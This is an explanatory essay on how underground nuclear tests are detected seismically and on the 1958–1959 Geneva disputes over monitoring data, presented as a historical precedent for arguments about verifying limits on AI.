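# Seismic detection of nuclear tests and the decoupling controversy: a precedent for disputes over AI verification

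## How underground nuclear tests are detected, and what verifying a ban requires

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn how a nuclear device performs. Since the early 1960s most tests have taken place underground. In the three decades that followed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, a rate that Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, put at about one a week. Governments have negotiated on and off since 1958 about banning all tests, and from the start they have had to consider whether others could tell if a state exploded a small nuclear device deep underground.

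Nuclear tests in the atmosphere or the ocean are fairly easy to detect. Satellites pick up the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere, and sea water carries sound so well that underwater microphones register the blast from a few kilograms of explosive thousands of kilometres away. When a test is underground, rock blocks the flash and can trap the radioactive debris, so the main evidence is the shaking of the ground. Seismologists, who study earthquakes, therefore do most of the work of monitoring underground tests.

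The history interests people who want verifiable limits on artificial intelligence (AI), because they too must ask whether one state could detect another's hidden violation, and how much certainty a government can reasonably demand before it signs. Experts measured in great detail how well nuclear tests could be monitored, but governments still disagreed about whether that was good enough.

### Seismic waves and the stations that record them

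An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, the explosion turns the nearest rock into gas at about a million degrees and drives a shock wave that crushes the rock it passes through. The shock weakens with distance until it only squeezes the rock, which then springs back. These cycles of squeezing and release travel through the Earth as seismic waves.

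The fastest seismic waves are P waves ("primary"), which move rock back and forth along the line of travel, as a sound wave moves air. S waves ("secondary") shake the rock sideways and cannot pass through liquids. Seismologists call P and S waves body waves because they travel through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel more slowly along the Earth's surface and arrive last, usually with a larger amplitude than the body waves.

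An explosion pushes outward about equally in every direction, so it makes mostly P waves. An earthquake, in which two blocks of the Earth's crust slip past each other along a fault, makes mostly S waves. Most methods of telling the two apart start from this difference, though a lopsided cavity or strain already stored in the rock will add some S waves to an explosion's signal.

Teleseismic waves, which pass deep through the Earth, remain readable at 2,000 to 9,000 kilometres, so a government can monitor a large country from stations outside its borders. Regional waves stay in the crust and the layer just beneath it, carry higher frequencies and mostly die out within about 2,000 kilometres, so using them requires stations in or near the country of interest. They may be the only usable signal from explosions below one kiloton (kt, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The National Academy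 of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) gives an example from the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Western seismologists had followed most of the testing there from afar, but they had missed 26 explosions, most of them under a kiloton, which researchers found when archives of regional recordings opened after the Soviet Union broke up.

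In its simplest form, a seismometer is a heavy mass hanging from a spring inside a frame fixed to the ground. When a wave shakes the frame, the mass tends to stay where it is, and the instrument measures the movement between them. Modern seismometers register movements about as small as the spacing between atoms, so detection is now limited by background noise rather than sensitivity. Wind, ocean waves and traffic keep the ground in constant slight motion, which can hide a weak signal. Operators therefore look for quiet places on hard rock, and some lower their instruments into boreholes about 100 metres deep.

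They can also build an array, a cluster of seismometers spread over a few kilometres. A wave from a distant source crosses the array at a predictable speed, reaching the sensors one after another. Analysts shift the recordings in time so that the wave lines up, then add them together. This strengthens the signal, while the noise, which differs from sensor to sensor, largely cancels out. The order of arrival also gives the direction of the source. On 11 July 1985 an array of 25 sensors in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of 0.25 kt from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the noise.

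The largest network built for this purpose is the International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs from Vienna. According to the CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring*, 50 primary seismic stations send their data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations send theirs on request. The rest of the system detects sound in the oceans and the air and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

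### Detecting, locating, identifying and measuring

Detection means noticing that an event has occurred. Thousands of signals reach a network every day, and analysts or their software must work out which came from the same source, a step called association. In practice they look for a P wave at three or more stations before counting an event as detected, because with fewer they cannot locate it precisely enough to be useful.

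Locating the event means finding its latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. The gap between the arrivals of the P and S waves gives the distance to the source, much as the pause between lightning and thunder gives the distance to a storm, and distances from three stations fix a point on the map. For routine work, analysts start with a guess and adjust it until the predicted arrival times match the recorded ones. The location has a margin of error, which matters legally because the 1996 treaty limits an on-site inspection of a suspicious event to an area of 1,000 square kilometres. Seismologists have taken that area as their target for accuracy.

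Identification means deciding whether an event was an earthquake or an explosion, and the main difficulty is the number of earthquakes. The National Academy of Sciences counted a little more than 7,000 a year worldwide at magnitude 4 and above, and about 60,000 at magnitude 3 and above. Richards and Zavales estimated that about ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves comparable in size to those from Rainier, a 1.7 kt US test in 1957 that was the first whose radioactive products stayed underground.

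Most earthquakes are easy to distinguish from explosions by their depth or location. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep to be explosions or in places where nobody could plausibly have set one off. For the rest, seismologists examine the ratio of P to S waves or, for larger events, the strength of the surface waves. Small events can still be hard to identify. On 31 December 1992, stations detected an event of about magnitude 2.5 near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, and specialists needed several months to establish that it was a very small earthquake.

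Mining explosions can also be mistaken for nuclear tests. Mine operators usually fire many small charges a fraction of a second apart, which leaves a recognisable pattern at high frequencies. But a single chemical charge fired deep underground produces the same kind of seismic waves as a small nuclear explosion, and only non-seismic evidence, such as radioactivity, can show which it was.

The remaining task is to estimate the explosion's yield, its energy in kilotons. This matters most under a treaty that permits tests up to a certain size, but it also matters under a total ban, because governments want to know how large a test could escape notice.

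### Magnitude and yield

Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude. For body waves the formula is mb = log(A/T) + B, where A is the greatest vertical movement of the ground in the first seconds of the P wave, T is the wave's period, and B corrects for the distance and depth of the source. Another scale, Ms, uses surface waves. Both scales are logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means ten times the ground motion, and an increase of 0.3 means about twice.

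The link between magnitude and yield has the general form

m = a + b log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons and a and b are constants that researchers work out from explosions of known size. For small explosions in hard rock at a fixed depth, the National Academy of Sciences used m = 4.4 + log Y. One kiloton then gives magnitude 4.4, and 100 tons gives 3.4. A government that wants to find 100-ton tests therefore has to look among tens of thousands of earthquakes a year.

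The constants depend on the rock around the device and on the region the waves cross. An explosion in soft, dry rock may need ten times the yield, or more, to reach the same magnitude as one in hard rock, while an explosion in clay or water may need only a tenth. The slope b is often less than 1, because testers bury larger devices deeper, where less of the energy goes into seismic waves. Even for hard rock, formulas differ. At magnitude 3.5 the simple conversion gives about 125 tons, while one fitted to Semipalatinsk gives 55. All these figures assume a coupled explosion, in which the device is packed tightly in the rock. Setting off the device inside a large cavity, known as decoupling, weakens the waves, so the usual conversion from magnitude to yield no longer holds.

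### What a threshold means to a would-be cheater

"Threshold" has several meanings in debates about test bans. A network's detection threshold is the size above which it detects events, and its identification threshold is the size above which analysts can classify them. For teleseismic signals the identification threshold is about half a magnitude unit higher, though for regional waves the two may nearly coincide. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences expected the finished monitoring system to detect coupled explosions of 30 to 60 tons in most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa. The CTBTO (2026) is more cautious, stating that its system can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes and upward, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, as consistent with a nuclear test. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is for detection and the second is for identification.

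Neither figure is a sharp cutoff, because noise varies and some paths through the Earth carry waves better than others. The same explosion might register clearly on a quiet night and be lost during a storm. A threshold should therefore include a probability, such as the size of event that a network will detect nine times in ten. Below that size, the chance of detection falls gradually. In April 2026 the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, acknowledged that his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, the news outlet Rudaw reported.

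At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Joshua Carmichael and colleagues tested whether earthquakes can hide the signals of explosions. They scaled down recordings of real explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, then inserted them into recordings of earthquakes. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025), their software detected a 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, but only 37 percent of the time when an earthquake about 250 kilometres away occurred within 100 seconds of the explosion. The result weakens an earlier assurance that earthquakes could not hide explosions. But 1.7 tons is a tiny yield, a tester cannot choose when an earthquake happens, and a 37 percent chance of discovery is still a serious risk for a government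 that stands to lose a treaty.

That risk also accumulates over a series of tests, which weapon designers often need. If each test independently has a 10 percent chance of detection, the probability that the network detects at least one is 41 percent after five tests and 65 percent after ten. Designers also cannot be sure that an experimental device will produce the planned yield, so a test meant to stay just under the threshold may exceed it. According to the National Academies' summary of their 2012 report, an evader in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America who wanted no more than a 10 percent chance of detection would have to stay below 1 kt, even with full decoupling.

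Evidence other than seismic waves could also expose a secret underground test. Underground tests often leak radioactivity. According to Russian accounts cited by the National Academy of Sciences, about half of the tests at Semipalatinsk and all of those at Novaya Zemlya did so. Decoupling would not reduce the amount of radioactive gas. Satellites can photograph drilling and excavation, and intelligence services intercept messages, run agents and interview defectors. In 1977 the Soviet Union alerted the United States to what looked like preparations for a South African test in the Kalahari desert, and the warning led to steps that stopped the work. US intelligence had missed the preparations, which shows that a capable service can overlook a test site but that another country's service may still find it.

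Earthquake researchers unintentionally add to the risk that a secret test will be detected, because they operate thousands of seismometers outside any treaty system. In 2019, the seismologist Keith Koper told Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists, that data from regional networks could help detect tests below 0.1 kt, which are difficult for the international system to detect.

### The meaning of verification

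Monitoring produces evidence, and verification is the wider process of using it to confirm that states are complying with a treaty and to discover violations. People must also judge how much evidence is enough, because instruments cannot determine this. A government's standard of adequacy is the level of detection and confidence it demands before it accepts a treaty as verifiable. According to Richards and Zavales, much of the trouble in test-ban debates arises when technical experts are asked what a network can do and end up judging whether that is acceptable.

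The Office of Technology Assessment explained the judgement with an analogy. Two countries agree to stay on their own sides of a river, which then freezes. Whether either crosses depends on the thickness of the ice (the chance of cheating undetected), the depth of the water (the consequences of being caught) and the value of what is on the far side (what cheating would gain). If the water is deep and the far side has little of value, both countries will stay where they are even if the ice is fairly thick. Two officials can therefore agree on the chance of detection and still disagree about the treaty, because one thinks small secret tests would bring a real military advantage and the other does not.

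Verification also depends on who holds the evidence. States rely heavily on national technical means, the monitoring they can do without entering another state's territory, such as satellites, aircraft that sample the air, and seismic stations abroad. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) judged the American means superior to the International Monitoring System, partly because the United States can focus them on countries of concern. But much of the data they collect is secret, and a government that cannot show its evidence will have trouble persuading others. The international system gives all member states the same data. The treaty leaves it to those states, not the CTBTO, to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

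Three treaties frame the history, and each draws on these methods in a different mix.

| Treaty | Year | What it bans | How states verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | National technical means |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | US and Soviet underground tests above 150 kt | National technical means, with an exchange of data on the test sites |
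| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | 1996 | All nuclear explosions | International Monitoring System and national technical means; on-site inspections after entry into force |

The CTBT has not entered into force. *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (CTBTO, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, but the treaty requires ratification by 44 specific states, and nine of those had not ratified by February 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) describes the United States, Russia and China as among the nuclear powers refusing to ratify. Most of the monitoring stations are nevertheless running, and the CTBTO had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities by February 2026. But no member can call for an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, and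 an inspection may be the only way to find out what happened when an event is too small to identify from seismic data.

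## The 1958 Geneva experts' agreement and the 1959 dispute over new test data

Governments took up a test ban in the 1950s largely because of fallout. In 1954 debris from Bravo, a 15-megaton US test, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Physicians and biologists warned that radioactive material was spreading around the world. But American negotiators wanted a working control system before any agreement, while the Soviet side wanted the agreement first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) traces this deadlock back to 1946.

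### How the experts came to meet

On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The United States was about to begin its own series, and President Dwight Eisenhower called the offer a "gimmick". On 8 April he wrote to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, proposing that technical experts from both sides meet to discuss controls. Khrushchev refused, arguing that a ban was a political matter and that a study of controls would only delay it. Eisenhower repeated the proposal on 28 April, describing such studies as "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and on 9 May Khrushchev accepted.

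The two governments understood that phrase differently. According to Richards and Zavales, Soviet officials took it to mean that a treaty would follow and that the experts would settle the formalities, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Jacobson and Stein add that the State Department sent the second letter without consulting the Department of Defense or the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US weapons programme. Nobody had worked out what the United States would do if Khrushchev agreed.

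The delegations reflected the same difference. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, told the American scientists to treat their task as purely technical and sent only junior diplomats with them. The physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, his colleague Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was regarded as neutral. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat.

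### The Bethe panel and the Rainier test

American officials already had one study of the subject. In January 1958 the National Security Council had asked how well the United States could detect secret tests and how a ban would affect both sides' weapons. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, gave the job to a panel under Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who supported arms control. The members all worked on nuclear weapons or on detecting foreign tests, but none was a seismologist.

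The panel submitted its report on 27 March, according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. In Richards and Zavales's summary, the panel concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons, and that a ban would bring the United States small risks and large political advantages. The text that the State Department has since published is less favourable to a ban, and says that the members could not agree whether a halt to testing would be a net military advantage or disadvantage. When Bethe presented the findings, the National Security Council spent about forty minutes on the military balance and about five on detection.

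The panel's only data on underground explosions came from Rainier, the 1.7 kt test of 19 September 1957. Fallout was forcing weapon designers to wait up to three weeks for a favourable wind, and they wanted to see whether they could test without it. They prepared the shot quickly and placed few instruments around it, but seismologists at a number of stations volunteered to look for its seismic waves.

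A dispute began at once over how far those waves had travelled. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that the most distant detection was at 250 miles (400 kilometres). After protests from scientists who knew the figure was wrong, it raised it to 3,700 kilometres, because a station at Fairbanks, Alaska, had recorded the explosion. However, the Fairbanks recording for that day also contained many other signals of about the same size. An analyst who knew the time of the test could find Rainier among them, but one who did not would probably have missed it.

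### The first-motion test

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. The scientists agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the ocean, although the Soviet delegates resisted for weeks before accepting that aircraft should collect radioactive debris. They had far more trouble agreeing on how to detect underground explosions.

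The Western experts trusted only one method for distinguishing an explosion from an earthquake, the direction of first motion. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first P wave should move the ground upward at every station. An earthquake pushes outward along some paths and pulls inward along others, so some stations should record a first movement downward. One clear downward movement is enough to identify an earthquake, so analysts could use the method to remove earthquakes from a list of suspicious events. They could not use it to prove that an event was an explosion, because all the stations recording upward movement may happen to lie where an earthquake pushed outward.

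The method also depends on a very small movement, the first motion of the wave. If background noise hides it, an analyst may mistake the next swing, which goes the opposite way, for the start of the signal, making an explosion look like an earthquake. To guard against this, the experts wanted a clear first motion at five stations, and they assumed that a signal twice as strong as the noise would be clear enough.

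### Three designs for a network

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced according to how far sound from an explosion travels through the air. Existing seismic stations would help with underground events. The Western scientists objected that a host country could easily falsify the records of its own stations, since swapping a few wires in a seismograph makes it record an upward movement as a downward one.

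Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, then calculated that the first-motion method would need about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more. Latter was at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and Brown was at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Fedorov made it clear that the Soviet Union would never accept so many stations.

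William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed a compromise that kept the American method but aimed to detect explosions of 5 kt instead of 1 kt. This reduced the number of land posts to between 160 and 170.

| Design | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov (Soviet Union) | 100 to 110 | By a Western estimate, identifies 5% of 1 kt explosions, 50% at 5 kt and 90% at 20 kt |
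| Latter and Brown (United States) | About 650 | Identifies 90% of events equivalent to 1 kt or more |
| Penney (Britain) | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Identifies 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt, and a small percentage at 1 kt |

Penney's design would place posts about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake-prone regions and 1,700 kilometres apart in quieter parts of the continents. Each post would have about ten seismometers and a staff of some thirty specialists. Latter and Brown's design would need four times as many posts, spaced about half as far apart.

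Both sides accepted Penney's plan. It would leave about a tenth of the earthquakes in the 5 kt range unidentified, which came to 20 events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Only an on-site inspection could settle such cases, and inspectors would have to search perhaps 100 to 200 square kilometres for each event. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off still needed more than two months to find radioactive material. The experts also left open who would order an inspection. The Western delegates wanted every unidentified event to qualify, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for member states.

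Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the American delegation, came home believing that the Soviet Union did not intend to cheat. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, he points out that the Soviet delegates had pressed for a network sensitive to 1 kt, when a government planning secret tests would have welcomed a less sensitive one. They had also accepted observers on sampling flights, 15 to 20 manned posts on Soviet soil and the principle of inspection. One weakness in his argument is that the 100 posts Fedorov first proposed could not have identified 1 kt explosions. Scoville himself thought that without inspections the network could not prevent deep underground tests of even moderate yield.

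The scientists chose a threshold of 90 percent at 5 kt before anyone in Washington had decided whether that was good enough. Fisk tried hard to find out whether Penney's system would be an acceptable risk for the United States, but he received no assurance. The public noticed only the conclusion that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed formal treaty negotiations and a pause in American testing. The negotiations began in Geneva on 31 October.

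### Evasion and Teller's objection

The experts had designed a network to tell explosions from earthquakes, and had given little attention to the possibility that a government would try to hide a test. Jacobson and Stein found that American delegates raised some methods of concealment, but the final report mentions them only in passing. Bethe presented a paper arguing that a cavity would not greatly muffle an explosion, a conclusion he later had to withdraw.

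Shortly before the conference, a Senate subcommittee under Hubert Humphrey asked more than thirty American earth scientists how they would conceal an underground test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) reports some of their answers. One was to connect the bomb to a seismograph so that it would go off during a large earthquake. Others were to fire it in dry, porous rock or beside a working mine, where tunnelling and blasting would attract no attention.

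The best-known critic was Edward Teller, a physicist at Livermore who had championed the hydrogen bomb. He complained that the Bethe panel had ignored deliberate evasion. That seems unfair, because *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists among the panel's appendices a paper by Brown and Bethe on concealing and detecting underground tests. But Teller's main argument did not depend on the panel's work. He had published it in January 1958, six months before the experts met, and it compared a test ban to Prohibition in the United States. In a contest with the police, he wrote, "the bootlegger has a great advantage". He argued that an open society would keep its promise, because too many people would have to join in breaking it, while a dictatorship could cheat in secret. He also argued that weapons technology was changing so fast that any control system would soon be out of date.

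Teller was right that the experts had assessed their network against natural earthquakes and not against someone trying to hide a test. A figure such as 90 percent at 5 kt describes how often analysts can classify ordinary earthquakes, and it may not hold when a tester chooses the rock, place and time. But in his argument Teller did not specify a detection threshold he would have accepted. Every network has such a threshold, so if any gap is reason enough to reject a treaty, better seismometers cannot make one acceptable. He also did not weigh what a cheater would gain from tests small enough to hide, or what the United States would lose if both sides went on testing.

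### The Hardtack II data

In October 1958, just before its testing pause began, the United States completed Hardtack II, a series of 37 explosions in Nevada. Barth counts seven underground explosions in the series, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales, like Jacobson and Stein, count eight and consider only two of them, Logan and Blanca, useful for judging a monitoring network. None disputes that Logan was 5 kt, but Barth gives Blanca as 22 kt and the others give 19. The counts of five and two may differ because they serve different purposes. A small explosion can supply a point on a graph of magnitude against yield even if distant stations never record it, and American scientists used Tamalpais, a shot of only 72 tons, in this way. The disagreements over the total number of underground explosions and Blanca's yield remain unresolved.

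American seismologists drew two unwelcome conclusions from these explosions. One was that they had overestimated the magnitude of Rainier. The new data showed that seven nearby stations that had recorded Rainier gave unusually high readings. Three other stations at similar distances had not recorded Rainier, and analysts had left them out of the average, which pushed it up further. The Americans now lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Because earthquakes are more common at lower magnitudes, they estimated that the number of earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of any given yield was about double the earlier figure.

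The seismologists also found that first motion had been weaker than expected at many stations. They decided that a signal had to be three times as strong as the noise, not twice, before they could trust the direction of its first motion.

The Geneva experts had expected 10 percent of the earthquakes in the 5 kt range to remain unidentified. The Americans now believed that there were twice as many such earthquakes and that the number left unidentified would be at least ten times higher. Together, these figures implied that the network would fail to identify about half of the earthquakes instead of a tenth. Its threshold for 90 percent identification would rise from 5 kt to about 20 kt unless the parties built many more stations.

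The US negotiator, James Wadsworth, gave this news to Tsarapkin on 5 January 1959. He later wrote that it "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered". Eisenhower was reportedly furious when he heard the findings, but he insisted on telling both the public and the Soviet side. The data would have been hard to keep secret, because many of the recordings were public and opponents of a ban had a strong motive to leak the rest. Wadsworth offered no plan for repairing the network, since officials in Washington could not agree on one.

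Tsarapkin refused to reopen the experts' report. He argued that a political negotiation needed a fixed basis, since new information could always turn up. He said the future control organisation could deal with the data, and that progress in science would make detection easier. He was right about the science, but that was no reason to ignore the existing measurements. The Americans were using new evidence to revise their estimate of what the network could do, so the charge that they were changing their demands does not fit.

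But the evidence was weak. The correction to Rainier's magnitude was 0.19, while the margin of error was 0.4 in either direction. The government scientists who first briefed the diplomats in November thought the changes lay within experimental error. Some of the presidential science advisers who approved the new estimates later felt they had acted too hastily. All the usable data came from explosions at one site, in a soft volcanic rock called tuff, and the testing pause prevented anyone from collecting more.

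### Romney's estimate and its errors

Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who led the evaluation of the data, gave the Senate a more pessimistic estimate on 28 January 1959. He said the Geneva network would leave 700 to 3,000 events a year that nobody could distinguish from 5 kt explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, 100 to 500 of these would occur in the Soviet Union and China; Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600. No government was likely to accept hundreds of foreign inspections a year, so the estimate made a verified total ban look hopeless.

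By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number for the two countries was about zero. Romney had combined three quantities, and later measurements corrected each of them.

He estimated that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above occur worldwide each year. Richards and Zavales, writing in 1996, gave 7,500. In 1959, reliable counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand, and seismologists had to extrapolate from them to the rest of the world.

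Romney also underestimated the network. He thought a system like Penney's could reliably detect events only down to a magnitude between 4 and 4.5, but by the 1990s seismologists expected to reach 3 to 3.5 with fewer stations.

The remaining error was in the conversion from yield to magnitude. American experts thought a magnitude of 4.75 meant an explosion of about 19 kt. The correct yield later turned out to be about 10 kt in the wet tuff of Nevada and only 2.5 kt in the hard rock at Semipalatinsk, so Soviet explosions would be much easier to detect than Romney supposed.

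All three errors made monitoring look harder than it was. Romney's earthquake count was about 2.7 times too high. A 5 kt explosion at Semipalatinsk also produces a magnitude of about 5.0, where he would have expected 4.4, and only a quarter to a third as many earthquakes exceed 5.0 as exceed 4.4 on modern counts. By a rough calculation, these two corrections reduce 500 ambiguous events to about 50. Better networks and identification methods removed the rest.

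None of this shows bad faith, because the Soviet Union had not yet carried out an underground nuclear test and Romney could not have known how strongly its rocks would transmit the waves. The mistake was to treat the result as firmer than it was. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation at the next round of talks, told Congress in April 1960 that the uncertainty about the number of small earthquakes was considerably larger than the whole change from Hardtack II. He thought Americans had probably given the new data too much importance.

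### Technical Working Group 2

After months of refusing, the Soviet Union agreed to let scientists examine the data. Technical Working Group 2 met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December 1959, with Fisk and Fedorov again leading their delegations. The American scientists had instructions to update the detection estimates, look for improvements and agree on criteria for inspections. Fedorov wanted to protect the 1958 report, which he treated almost as a legal document. According to Barth's account, based on the verbatim records, the scientists disagreed about nearly every step in reasoning from ground motion to conclusions about a treaty.

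The dispute began with the instruments. Most of the American recordings came from the Benioff seismograph, which US seismologists considered the best available for short-period waves. The Soviet delegates objected that it distorted signals and did not match the instrument recommended in 1958, and that its data therefore had no bearing on the Geneva network. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph met the specification, including the Soviet ones. Fedorov remarked that their own report, unlike the Bible, was not open to many interpretations.

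According to Jacobson and Stein, the Russian and English texts of that report differed, and each delegation had been reading a specification that suited its own equipment. When the Americans discovered this, they built a seismograph to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma on 9 December next to one like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading recorded the first motion considerably less clearly. This was the closest the meeting came to settling a disagreement by experiment. One earthquake is a small sample, but the Soviet scientists offered no comparable test and continued to reject the data.

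#### Which stations to count

The delegates also disagreed about which readings to include. For Blanca, the largest of the explosions, the Americans averaged all their readings and obtained magnitude 4.8. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko obtained 5.1 after leaving some stations out. He excluded two in southern California, Woody and Barrett, because their readings were far lower than the others. He also excluded every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion.

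The second exclusion had a physical justification. Seismic waves travel more slowly in a layer several hundred kilometres below the Earth's surface. The layer spreads the waves out, so stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion receive weak signals or none. Seismologists call this belt the shadow zone, and including its readings lowers the explosion's average magnitude. Richards and Zavales regard the objection to including them as one of the more substantive Soviet criticisms, along with the complaint that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

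John Tukey, a leading American statistician, answered that his profession would look at Riznichenko's procedure "in a very peculiar way". His concern was reasonable, because an analyst who discards readings after seeing them can move an average in the direction he prefers. But using every reading does not remove a bias that the Earth introduces. The sound remedy would have been to use many explosions of known size to work out a correction for each distance, but in 1959 nobody had enough of them.

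The dispute also covered how to define magnitude. Charles Richter had designed his original scale for local earthquakes in California, and seismologists had since developed other scales for distant earthquakes. The scales did not quite agree, and no reliable formula connected them. Riznichenko suggested that a seismologist who wanted low values would choose the local scale. Romney called Riznichenko's presentation an incredibly complicated distortion.

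#### Two lines through the same data

These choices determined how each side related magnitude to yield. In Barth's account, Romney proposed

M = 3.65 + log Y

and the Soviet scientists, who had recalculated some magnitudes and dropped the smaller explosions, proposed

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

where Y is again the yield in kilotons. For an explosion of 1 kt, log Y is zero, so the first formula gives magnitude 3.65 and the second 4.2. The Soviet line starts higher but rises more slowly, and the two meet at about 45 kt. The delegations were therefore close to agreement on large explosions and furthest apart on small ones, which were the ones that a cheater would be most likely to try.

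Richards and Zavales attribute a different formula to Romney, m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, which they believe he was using in early 1959. The Americans had reported magnitudes of 4.06, 4.4 and 4.8 for Rainier, Logan and Blanca. If Blanca was 19 kt, this formula gives 4.05, 4.37 and 4.75, a closer fit than the 3.88, 4.35 and 4.93 from Barth's version. It also agrees with the American practice of equating magnitude 4.75 with about 19 kt. Barth's formula may come from a later fit that included the smallest explosions, which would make the line steeper. If the Americans had argued from the formula that Richards and Zavales give, the gap at 1 kt would have been 0.3 of a magnitude unit instead of 0.55.

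| Formula | 1 kt | 5 kt | 20 kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, according to Barth | 3.65 | 4.35 | 4.95 |
| Romney, according to Richards and Zavales | 3.90 | 4.37 | 4.77 |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.07 |
| Nevada, wet tuff (published 1981) | 3.92 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| Semipalatinsk, hard rock (published 1992) | 4.45 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The difference of half a magnitude unit changed the estimated number of earthquakes that could be confused with a 1 kt explosion. The experts of 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than such an explosion. The Americans now said 25,000. The Soviet scientists said 7,400, and in their final report 3,000.

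These claims can be checked against the National Academy of Sciences' earthquake counts, which are about 7,000 a year above magnitude 4 and 60,000 above magnitude 3. The counts imply roughly 15,000 earthquakes a year above magnitude 3.65 and 4,600 above 4.2. The choice of formula therefore changes the number by a factor of about three, which is enough to explain the difference between 25,000 and 7,400. The later Soviet reduction to 3,000 must have had another cause. Under the 1981 formula for Nevada, about 8,000 earthquakes a year exceed the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion there, which is close to the experts' 1958 estimate from Rainier alone. For Semipalatinsk, the figure is a little under 3,000. The final Soviet number was thus about right for Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union would later test, but too low for the rock the delegates were discussing.

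#### Science along national lines

Every Soviet interpretation of the data made monitoring look easier, which supported Moscow's demand for an immediate total ban under the 1958 terms. The American interpretations made it look harder, which supported Washington's demand for stronger controls. Barth found that a scientist's nationality predicted his position on every technical question. Personal opinions about a ban did not predict these positions. Bethe wanted a ban and Albert Latter, a RAND physicist and Richard's brother, opposed one, yet both supported the American case.

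Barth found no sign in the records that the American or Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The American scientists had no instructions to disagree with their Soviet colleagues, and the Soviet scientists could point to real gaps in the data. There was data from so few explosions that a seismologist could defend several choices of stations, scales and formulas, and each delegation consistently preferred the ones that helped its government. The British were a partial exception, since they sided with the Americans on most points but not on magnitude or the number of equivalent earthquakes, where the American case was weakest.

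The disagreement over data prevented agreement on inspections. The Soviet scientists proposed rules for classifying an event as an earthquake, for example if it lay deeper than anyone could drill. The Americans calculated that the full set of Soviet criteria would have classified Logan and Blanca, both nuclear explosions, as earthquakes. The American proposal had the opposite fault of leaving most recorded events under suspicion. Fedorov complained that this reversed the principle of selection. Fisk's team agreed that it did, but answered that existing knowledge did not allow them to classify more events as earthquakes.

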